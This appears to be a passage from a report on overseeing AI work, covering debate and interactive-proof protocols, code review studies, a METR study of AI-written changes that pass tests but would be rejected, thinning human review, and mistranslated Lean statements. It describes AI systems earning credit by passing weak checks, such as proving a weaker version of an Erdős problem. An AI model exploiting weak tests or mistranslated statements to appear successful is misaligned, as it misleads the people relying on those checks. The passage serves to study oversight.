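The protocol can reject honest arguments. Suppose a correct argument has 100 necessary steps, and the estimator gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. If the steps could fail independently, the whole argument would have only a 37 percent chance of holding. The prover correctly gives each step a 100 percent chance, but can show only that each estimate is one percentage point too low. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if it can find a *stable* way to break up the claim, so that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on whether the whole is true. If no stable breakdown exists, the protocol rejects even a correct argument. The researchers defend this by saying that people should distrust an argument that depends on very precise judgments about many vague claims.

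The main theorem also depends on exactly how stability is defined. The original version mistakenly used conditional probabilities (the chance that one part is true given others), and a July 2026 revision corrected this to the probability of each part taken alone. All of these results concern idealised players, and a real judge could still be wrong about the last small claim.

### Bounding the judge's own mistakes

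An *interactive proof* uses one model instead of two. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks it questions, often chosen at random, that are likely to expose a false claim. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, extends such proofs to tasks that require occasional human judgments, with a program as the verifier. Like most formal work on debate, it treats those judgments as correct by definition.

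Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption. In their scheme the verifier is a person who may carry out a check badly. Let *q* be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* a lower limit on the chance that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so

chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it only after a set number of passes. More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident.

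In their worked example, an AI system claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. The verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the two original tables in turn, and separately multiplies it by the claimed product. If the product is right, the two results match. If it is wrong anywhere, they differ at least half the time, so *q* is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person does each check correctly about 99 percent of the time, which puts the chance that a wrong product passes one check at about 50.5 percent. They also assume that the AI system gives a usable reply 99 percent of the time. Their formulas then give these limits for a fixed amount of reviewing effort:

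| Checks passed | Wrong product accepted (at most) | Right product accepted (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 13% | 95% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 93% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 87% |

Five is the only number of checks that accepts at most 5 percent of wrong products and at least 90 percent of right ones. With six, the person has less effort to spend on each, and right products fail too often. Multiplying the tables directly would be a perfect check if the person made no mistakes, but under the same assumptions, mistakes could let a wrong product through 6.2 percent of the time. That comparison is fragile, because if direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, the figure would fall to 3.4 percent and the single large check would also meet both targets. Nobody has yet measured these error rates in people.

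Multiplying the limits this way is valid only if each one holds regardless of what happened in earlier checks. Drawing a new random column for each check ensures this for *q*. If the same column were used five times, a wrong product that passed once would pass every time. The reviewer's mistakes can also be correlated. Suppose that 10 percent of wrong claims contain an error that the reviewer misunderstands and will never catch, and that each check catches the others half the time. After five checks, 12.8 percent of wrong claims get through instead of about 3 percent, and no number of further checks brings the share below 10 percent. Questions that follow the conversation are risky for a similar reason, since the AI system's replies can steer the reviewer away from the flaw. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the reviewer mix such questions with random ones, and count only the protection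 from the random ones.

Small checks also need a reasonable chance of exposing an error. Suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the claim breaks down into 100 requirements. Checking one at random may have only a 1 percent chance of finding a conflict. If the organiser does each check correctly 90 percent of the time, reducing the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5 percent takes 332 random checks. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. The matrix check works much better because every random column has a good chance of revealing an error anywhere in the table.

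Zhang and colleagues also ran conversations in which one model questioned another, but without fixed checks or guaranteed error rates. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 66.9 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 14.9 percent of its wrong ones without a change, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25.0 percent of the right answers and 32.1 percent of the wrong ones, so its approval was, if anything, slight evidence that an answer was wrong. When a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioned the stronger GPT-5.5 on the same questions, the ratio was about 2.

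## Code review and whether a change does its job

Programmers have reviewed one another's work for decades, usually with more relevant knowledge than the non-experts who checked GPT-4's answers about surgery. In most companies and open-source projects, a programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a *pull request*, which shows the change line by line beside the existing code and includes an explanation of its purpose. Colleagues read and comment on it, then approve it or ask for more work. Once they approve it, someone *merges* the change, which makes it part of the program.

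One approval can cover the claims that a change does what its author says, that it breaks nothing else, and that other people will be able to understand the code next year. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that the tests pass and the names follow the team's conventions, but working out whether the change behaves properly in every situation it will meet takes much longer.

### What reviewers find

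In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified the findings of 32 code reviews. Nine were review meetings that Mäntylä observed at a company that makes engineering design software, and 23 came from a university course. The researchers called a defect *functional* if it could make the program fail when it runs. An *evolvability* defect, or maintenance defect, makes the code harder to understand, change or extend.

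| | Company | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 9 | 23 |
| Defects found | 388 | 371 |
| Functional, as a share of all findings | about 20% | 13% |
| Maintenance, as a share of findings without false alarms | 77% | 85% |

Overall, about 75 percent of the findings had no effect on what the software visibly did. When Mäntylä couldn't tell which kind a defect was and couldn't ask the author, he counted it as functional, so the true share of non-functional findings may be slightly higher. Other researchers later classified more than 1,400 changes to reviewed code in two open-source projects and found the same three-to-one ratio.

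Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft. In each group, 44 percent chose finding defects as their main reason for doing reviews, more than chose any other reason. They also classified 570 comments from real reviews. Only 14 percent were about defects, while 29 percent suggested improvements such as making code clearer or removing unused parts. Most of the defect comments concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten special case. Six of the 570 comments raised a high-level problem and five raised a security problem.

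### Whether reviewers are substituting

The three-to-one ratio is poor evidence that reviewers look for untidy code because bugs are hard to find, since the ratio depends on which defects were there to find. Suppose a change starts with 30 functional and 30 maintenance defects, and its author tests it and fixes 20 of the functional ones. A reviewer who then catches half of each kind will report 5 functional defects and 15 maintenance defects. The ratio is three to one even though the reviewer was equally good at finding both kinds.

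Something like this happened in both of Mäntylä and Lassenius's samples. The company's programmers tried out their features before each review. The students had tested their code in an earlier exercise. A course assistant graded their programs by counting failures, and each group reviewed the program with the fewest failures among its members. Mäntylä and Lassenius also compared their results with another set of reviews, where functional defects made up a larger share of the defects found. They think the likely reason is that this code had been tested less, since it had passed only a minimal set of acceptance tests.

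A count of findings doesn't measure effort either. A reviewer may spend an hour confirming that a calculation is right and leave only two remarks about variable names. The Microsoft figures have another weakness. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments, so they missed any obvious bug that an author fixed without replying after one remark. They also counted replies and questions as comments. Defects made up about a third of the comments that reported a defect or suggested an improvement.

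Ease of maintenance can also be consequential. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that compared pairs of programs with the same functions but different structure. In one experiment, changes took 28 percent longer and fixing errors took 36 percent longer in the worse-structured program. In the other, the two figures were reversed. Only about a tenth of the maintenance defects in Mäntylä and Lassenius's own data concerned layout, which software can mostly correct automatically. At the company, more than half concerned the structure of the code, and some of those took expertise to spot. For a product that will be used for ten years, a reviewer who finds such problems is checking a consequential claim, though not the claim that the program works.

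The interviews at Microsoft are better evidence of substitution than the counts are. Some programmers complained that colleagues "focus on formatting mistakes because they are easy". A senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code. Others admitted that they look for obvious bugs when they review code they don't normally work on.

The last group knew they were doing the easier task, and the survey suggests why. Programmers said finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. Ninety-one percent said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82 percent said people who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. So the main obstacle at Microsoft was probably that reviewers didn't know the particular code well enough. Telling such a reviewer to concentrate on bugs would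 help less than choosing one who knows the files.

Review may still prevent bugs. Even if only a small share of review comments mention bugs, those comments can prevent a lot of damage. Bavota and Russo (2015) cite research in which the parts of a program with the highest share of reviewed changes tended to need fewer fixes after release. This is a correlation, and teams that review carefully may also test carefully.

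### What directs a reviewer's attention

Researchers can measure how many bugs reviewers miss only if they know how many there were. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) therefore put known faults into two changes to a small Java game. One change contained four bugs and two maintenance problems, and the other contained five bugs and three maintenance problems. Most of the bugs were typical mistakes, such as a careless copy-and-paste or a wrong boundary check.

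The 93 developers completed more than 150 reviews on a web page that resembled ordinary review software. Some saw the new tests first, some saw the program code first, and some saw only the program code. Those who had both could switch between them. Advocates of reading tests first say that tests show what a change is supposed to do, which should make its bugs easier to see.

Developers who started with the tests found the same proportion of bugs in the program as developers who started with the program code. They found more of the bugs in the tests, but fewer of the maintenance problems in the program. The order shifted their attention without making the review better overall. A team that approves changes because the tests pass still has good reason to read the tests first, since a bug in a test can let many later faults through unnoticed. Most of the developers whom Spadini and colleagues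 later asked preferred to start with the program code, which they considered more important.

Checklists also seem to have limited effect, although the evidence is only observational. The students in the 2009 study had a checklist with 22 items about functional defects and 12 about maintenance defects, and 60 percent of the students said they used it. Maintenance defects still made up 85 percent of their genuine findings. The company had a 90-item checklist divided almost evenly between the two kinds of defect, but some employees didn't know it existed.

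In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) gave 385 participants a code change to review, along with a proposed revision to one piece of it. Platforms such as GitHub let people accept such revisions with one click. The researchers varied how complex the code was, whether the revision was correct, and whether it was labeled as written by a human or an AI system. Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label made no statistically detectable difference.

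This pattern may arise because reviewers fall back on an easier judgment, such as whether the revision looks reasonable, when it becomes too demanding to judge whether the change does its job. It could also arise because complex mistakes are harder to see, and acceptance rates can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a reviewer's approval is least informative for the code where people most need a second opinion.

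### When the tests pass

Passing automated tests is the most common checkable attribute in programming. A test runs part of the program and compares the result with what the test's author expected. Tests decide most published scores for AI programming systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and an AI system gets credit for a problem if its change passes the tests.

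In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how many of those changes the projects would want. It hired four *maintainers*, the people who decide what goes into a project: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models, released between 2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 of the problems. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes they saw, but not which ones.

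Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They accepted 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided every AI system's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a system whose changes the maintainers accepted as often as the human ones would score 100 percent. On average, the models' merge rates were 35 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

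METR's counts imply that about 56 percent of the AI systems' attempts passed the tests and that about 32 percent were acceptable after the adjustment. METR assumed that an acceptable change always passes. Its small check supported this, since the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for only one of 27 problems. Under that assumption, the tests passed about 35 percent of unacceptable changes (24 of every 68). A pass was nearly three times as likely for an acceptable change as for an unacceptable one, and it raised the probability that a change was acceptable from about 32 to about 57 percent.

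The benchmark's tests were informative, far more so than the few simple tests that timed raters wrote in Wen's experiment. People had screened the benchmark to remove tests that would reject a valid fix, but that screening does not stop an inadequate fix from passing.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for turning down a change that had passed:

- **Core functionality.** The change didn't properly solve the reported problem, or had bugs.
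- **Damage elsewhere.** It solved the problem but broke other code.
- **Code quality.** It was wordy, for example, or ignored the project's standards.

Only the first two contradict the claim that the change does its job. The mix differed between models. METR found that more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the tests than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also reported more failures of core functionality among the passing changes. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would once have failed the tests passed with only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how often tests passed a change that didn't work. It is a better estimate of how far a test score overstates the share of changes a project would accept as they stand.

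Maintainers' fussiness explains at most part of the gap. METR also asked how close each change was to being acceptable, and counted it as a success if it was at least 80 percent of the way there. About 85 percent of the human changes met that standard, but the AI systems' scores were again roughly half their test scores.

METR listed several reasons for caution. The AI systems had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after hearing the reviewer's objections. The result therefore doesn't show that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. The maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks they normally use. They may also have recognised some of the human changes, since these were already part of the projects. If that made them more generous to the human changes, the 68 percent is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

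The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 55 to 81 percent, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR found that test scores were rising about 10 points a year faster than merge rates, but this difference was much smaller and far from significant when METR counted only the best model at each date.

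The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current systems write acceptable code. Passing tests is likely to remain a weak measure for newer models, because tests can only check the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and they don't check whether the code belongs in the project at all.

### Reviewing code that an AI system wrote

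Many reviewers say they know that passing tests is not enough. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| Respondents' answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| **What most often suffices for approval** | | |
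| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| I can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| The author's or prompter's explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **What I do about a part I can't verify in time** | | |
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

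For human-written changes, respondents most often chose the checkable attribute. That may be more reasonable than it looks, because reviewers also know something about the colleague who wrote the change. Seventy-eight percent said the author's track record influenced their initial trust. A change that passes is more likely to work if it comes from a careful programmer than from a stranger. When an AI system wrote the code, respondents lacked that information and said they would do more of the reasoning themselves. Some also distrusted the tests that came with AI-written changes, saying they were shallow or missed the risky behaviour.

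These are self-reports, and the survey design may have exaggerated the contrast. Someone who has just described how they review a colleague's code, and is then asked the same question about AI, can easily guess that the researchers expect a different answer. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, where participants had to accept or reject a revision, an AI label had no detectable effect. Both results could be right, because deciding on one small revision is different from approving a whole change. But Singh and colleagues observed decisions, so their experiment is better evidence on whether the stated caution affects them.

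Comments on real AI-written changes seem to focus on substance more than the older studies would suggest. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to sort about 19,000 comments on about 3,200 AI-written pull requests. The largest group, at 38.5 percent, concerned functionality, logic and building features. Restructuring accounted for 14 percent, documentation for 11, style for 10 and security for 3. The 38.5 percent isn't directly comparable to the older 25 percent, because a suggestion to build a feature differently would count in the new category without being a bug report. The model's labels also differed from a human annotator's on about one comment in five.

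Acceptance rates can't show whether the reviewers are right. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that some researchers find AI-written changes are accepted less often than human-written ones and others find they are accepted more often, even though many of them used the same collection of pull requests. The results depend on which AI systems, projects and cut-offs the researchers include.

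Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, report from the same survey that respondents were more willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in scope and came with an explanation of its reasons and validation beyond the automatic checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. Most of these conditions give the reviewer something to investigate. Having a named owner does more, because the owner has a reason to look for faults before the reviewer does.

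### Twice the output with no rise in the share of reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 they had roughly done so, and about 90 percent of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

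| Measure | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but its number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. Reviewers dealt with the extra work mostly by approving changes without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of changes with no human review rose from 11 to 32 percent, so the number of such changes increased about ninefold.

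Human review had become thinner for AI-written and other changes alike. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were just as likely to have a human review and drew about 9 percent more comments.

A similar decline shows up in open-source projects for AI research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), humans formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without detectable AI use throughout the period from early 2024 to June 2026. But comments on those pull requests fell to 46 percent of their early-2024 rate, and comments on AI-assisted ones to 36 percent. A manager who tracked only whether each change had a review would have seen no decline. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved or that software now handles trivial remarks, so the figures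 don't prove that people read less carefully.

Across the company, the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo merged changes, declined slightly. One would expect that share to rise if thinner review had let many more faults through. Each developer opened about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues also checked whether authors soon had to repair their AI-written changes. In the 7 or 14 days after merging one, an author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature.

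This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues interpret it that way. But whether a change was reverted is another checkable attribute. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. An undiscovered security hole causes no revert. Neither does code that works now but will be hard to change later, which is the kind of problem reviewers have traditionally found most often.

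The share of reverts can also stay level while quality falls. If 5 percent of changes are faulty and developers revert 40 percent of the faulty ones, reverts amount to 2 percent of all changes. If the faulty share rises to 8 percent but developers revert only a quarter of them, the figure is still 2 percent. Both shifts are plausible at a company like this one. People who approve code without studying it are less likely to recognise it later as the source of a problem, and AI tools make it easier to write a repair instead of reverting the change. Rapid growth also lowers the share for a while, because this month's reverts mostly concern last month's smaller number of changes.

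Another figure from the same company is less reassuring. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so bug fixes' share of pull requests rose by about 44 percent. The data don't show whether developers were clearing old faults that nobody had previously had time for or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The classification also relied on titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do, so part of the increase may be an artefact.

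The company could find out more directly by paying engineers who know the code to examine a random sample of merged changes thoroughly every few months. If the engineers also traced each bug fix back to the change that introduced the fault, they would learn whether the extra fixes were clearing old bugs or introducing new ones.

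## Machine-checked proofs and the statements they prove

Tests try a program on some of its possible inputs, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case. Many mathematicians and AI companies now write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. If Lean accepts a proof, readers don't have to worry that the author skipped a case, but they still have to check that the theorem Lean verified is the one the author announced.

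### What Lean guarantees

A Lean file contains a *formal statement*, in which every term has an exact definition, and its proof. A small program called the *kernel* confirms that each step follows from the definitions, theorems already proved and a few axioms. Authors who haven't yet proved something can write "sorry" in place of the proof, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains, so a file can compile with a proof missing. Readers can find missing proofs with a command that lists every axiom a theorem ultimately relies on. For the main results of *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper, the list contains only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

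The software around the kernel has occasionally failed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one proof-search command report success without producing a theorem the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on the bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and a separate program called comparator now checks proofs against a conservative list of axioms.

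If the kernel accepts a proof and the list of axioms is clean, the formal statement is true, which is a stronger guarantee than any test suite or human reviewer can offer. But the kernel doesn't have the paper, so it can't check that the formal statement means the same thing as the paper's theorem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that OpenAI's proof on a problem he had worked on for years was correct, and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean formalisation. That presumption is sensible, provided somebody has compared the formal statement with the theorem in the paper.

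### Three versions of one theorem

By a theorem of calculus, every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends.) *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three ways of writing this theorem in Lean. In the table, *f* is a continuous function and *K* is a compact set.

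| Version | What it states | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If *K* is not empty, some *x* in *K* satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K* | True, and the intended theorem |
| Missing condition | Some *x* in *K* satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K* | False, because an empty *K* contains no *x* |
| Swapped quantifiers | If *K* is not empty, then for every *y* in *K* there is some *x* in *K* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | True, because one can choose *x* = *y* |

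The faithful version requires a single *x* with *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*y*) for every *y*. The swapped version lets *x* depend on *y*, so choosing *x* = *y* always works, whether or not *f* is continuous or *K* is compact. It holds, for example, for *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where *f* has no maximum.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Anyone who tried to prove the second would fail, and might then discover the missing condition. The third has a one-line proof, so someone could give it the name of the famous theorem, and the file would pass every check that Lean performs without proving anything about maxima.

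Trying to prove a formal translation of a problem tends to reveal when the translation is stronger than the original, but not when it is weaker. A weaker translation is usually easier to prove, so an AI system credited for finished proofs will do better on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a database of Paul Erdős's problems by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof turned up. A surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is a good reason to reread the formal statement.

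A recent OpenAI release also omits a condition. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, point to a manuscript about a hyperbolic group (an object from geometry) that requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles). The Lean version omits the dimension requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. The Lean proof is still valid, but the effect of the omission depends on the condition's role. If a theorem assumes that a shape is two-dimensional, dropping the assumption gives a stronger theorem, which includes the original. If the theorem asserts that a two-dimensional shape exists, dropping the condition gives a weaker theorem, and someone must establish the dimension separately.

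### How often translations go wrong

Mohammad and Sheikh provide the closest thing to a base rate for mistranslated statements. They randomly sampled 400 outputs from an *autoformaliser*, a model that translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. About 19 percent of its statements in graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the originals. The figure covers only one system, which they don't name, and is weak evidence about statements that experts have reviewed.

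They also measured how well several checks catch unfaithful translations, most of which they made by altering correct statements according to fixed rules. Each check wrongly rejected 2 or 3 percent of faithful statements. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Check | Unfaithful statements caught | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the statement as well formed | 11.4% | 1.1 |
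| An automatic search finds a proof | 41.2% | 1.6 |
| A language model judges it faithful | 63.3% | 2.6 |
| Its logical consequences match the original's | 89.6% | 9.3 |

If 81 percent of statements are faithful to begin with, finding a proof of a statement raises the probability that it is faithful to only about 88 percent. The proof search caught missing conditions most often, at 62 percent, probably because dropping a condition often makes a statement false.

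Mohammad and Sheikh's own method, in the last row, generates related statements and uses Lean to test which of them the translation implies and which imply it. But an implication holds whenever its conclusion is true, so any two proved theorems imply each other. Even with a perfect prover, this test could not distinguish the faithful version of the maximum theorem from the swapped one. The method's success must therefore depend partly on some translations being false and partly on the 30-second limit on each proof search.

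Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to score theorem-proving models. Counting forks and revised editions, the audit covered 13 versions and about 10,000 problems. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with mechanical confirmation of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Neither number is an error rate, because the versions overlap, one problem can trigger several checkers, and many findings are only warnings. ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems, accounts for 208 of those 398, apparently because of 199 findings about axioms.

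Many of the warnings concern arithmetic. Lean defines division by zero as zero, and for natural numbers it defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning without producing an error. Other faults come from the translation itself. In an early version of CombiBench, one problem assumed that no smaller number had a certain property, although Lean could easily prove that one did. Since the assumptions contradicted each other, any conclusion followed from them.

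A missing condition can be harmless. One of the audit's examples is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the requirement that the space be finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the requirement essential, but the Lean version is a more general theorem that also holds in infinite dimensions, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement.

These faults distort the scores of theorem-proving models in both directions. After the researchers corrected 20 problems that had been impossible to prove, one model solved three of them and another solved two. Repairs to another collection, ProofNet, made overly weak statements harder to prove, and the models' scores fell. A collection with both kinds of fault can produce a plausible average score even though the results on many individual problems are wrong.

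### A benchmark built from repairs

Qiu and colleagues tested whether language models can tell if a mathematical claim in ordinary language agrees with its Lean version, a comparison Lean can't make. Their benchmark has 197 cases from 18 Lean projects. Each contains the claim, the Lean version and the definitions needed to interpret that version, but no proofs.

In 110 of the 197 cases, the Lean statement didn't match its source. This doesn't estimate how often Lean statements are wrong in general, because the researchers found cases by searching project histories, issue reports and proposed changes for signs of corrections. They then recovered the versions from before and after, and 138 of the cases belong to such pairs. Three projects supplied 94 of the cases, and the researchers left out several OpenAI and Anthropic repositories that lacked a traceable history. They also counted a Lean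 statement as misaligned if it was strictly stronger than its source, although proving a stronger statement also proves the source's claim.

One of the repaired theorems concerns the running total of a series of random steps. It was meant to assume that the next step averages zero, given everything known so far. Because of a slip in a supporting definition, the early Lean version also assumed that the next step was already known. A known quantity that averages zero is zero, so the theorem covered only totals that never change.

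GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest accuracy, at 0.827. Calling every case misaligned would have scored 0.56. The researchers also tried a longer prompt that asked for a step-by-step comparison. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and exclude the few replies that gave no usable verdict.

| Prompt for GPT-6.1 Sol | Accuracy | Misaligned cases approved | Aligned cases approved | Likelihood ratio of approval |
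|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.827 | 21 of 110 | 74 of 86 | 4.5 |
| Step by step | 0.746 | 8 of 109 | 46 of 85 | 7.4 |

The longer prompt lowered accuracy because it made the model reject many more good statements. But the model also accepted less than half as many bad ones, so its approval was better evidence that a statement was good. A project whose experts can recheck everything the model rejects should probably use the longer prompt, even though the short prompt had higher accuracy.

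GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference labels, and a person decided the cases where its verdict was uncertain or conflicted with the repair history. GPT-6 Astra also reviewed the explanations for 101 correct rejections under the longer prompt and judged that 92 matched the reference reasons. In one of the other nine, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly rejected a statement but dismissed its actual fault with a false claim about algebra.

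### What nobody has to read

In late 2026 Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the proof runs to about fourteen million lines. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than five months. But a mathematician who knows Lean can compare the formal statement with the theorem in minutes, because the theorem is only that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2.

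Machine-checked proofs are a great success for oversight. Lean reduces a claim that nobody could check by reading to one that a person can check properly. Unlike interactive proofs that rely on random questions, it leaves no accepted chance of error in the part it checks. Formal proofs are also becoming quick to write. OpenAI says it took 17 hours to formalise and verify in Lean its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*).

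Reviewers still have to read more than the final line, because a statement can depend on definitions in many files. The main theorem of one project, on Brownian motion (a mathematical model of random movement), has 227 linked items behind it. Qiu and colleagues report that a tool called Lean Compass picked out 14 of them for people to review. It keeps the items that affect what the theorem means and drops those used only to prove it. Dropping them is safe because, even if a lemma inside the proof doesn't mean what its author intended, the kernel has confirmed that the main theorem follows from what the lemma does state. But if a definition in the main theorem is wrong, the kernel can accept a proof of a statement the author didn't intend.

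In LeanReviewBench, the median case involved 10 items from the project, so the reading is often manageable. Two cases involved more than 4,700.

Reviewing definitions for an entire subject takes much longer. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, had AI agents translate a logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean. Experts then spent about six person-months giving feedback and rewriting roughly 30 percent of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems. That is around three hours for each of the 341 formalised items.

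One mistake in that project was in a rule for proving that a statement holds for all objects. The textbook permits the step only under two conditions, one of which ensures that the object in the argument is arbitrary. Without that condition, the rule could lead from a fact about one special object to a claim about all objects. The agents left out both conditions, and Lean accepted the definition because it allows users to define a flawed system of logic. Nobody noticed the mistake until the agents had repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem. They could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, and an expert had to trace the failure to the faulty rule. Agents who inherited other false statements built workarounds that experts later had to undo.

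Some projects now review statements before proving them. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), reviewers compared the definitions, assumptions and conclusion of each milestone with the mathematics it was supposed to express. The project kept the final statements and the supporting proofs in separate files, so reviewers could judge the statements without following the agents' work. If reviewers corrected a shared statement, the coordinator reopened every review that depended on it.

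*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a check of the completed proof of a central theorem behind a result in quantum computing. Software first confirmed that the proof had no unfinished steps or extra axioms. One of the original paper's authors and the formalisation team then traced every definition in the main statement down to Lean's basic terms, looking for added assumptions or a weakened conclusion. This is a good division of labour, because software handled the tedious checks and left people those that require knowing what the theorem is supposed to mean.

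### How outside experts checked the Yang–Mills proof

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only school arithmetic, but many important claims in physics rest on concepts that are much harder to define. *Calabi-Yau at 50* jokes about asking Lean to define a quantum field theory and getting the reply "sorry, we do not have that definition yet". In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five outside physicists and mathematicians examined it.

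Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. In its statement of 3 November, the committee said it was comparing the Lean definitions and problem statements with those standard in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal version agreed with OpenAI's written treatment.

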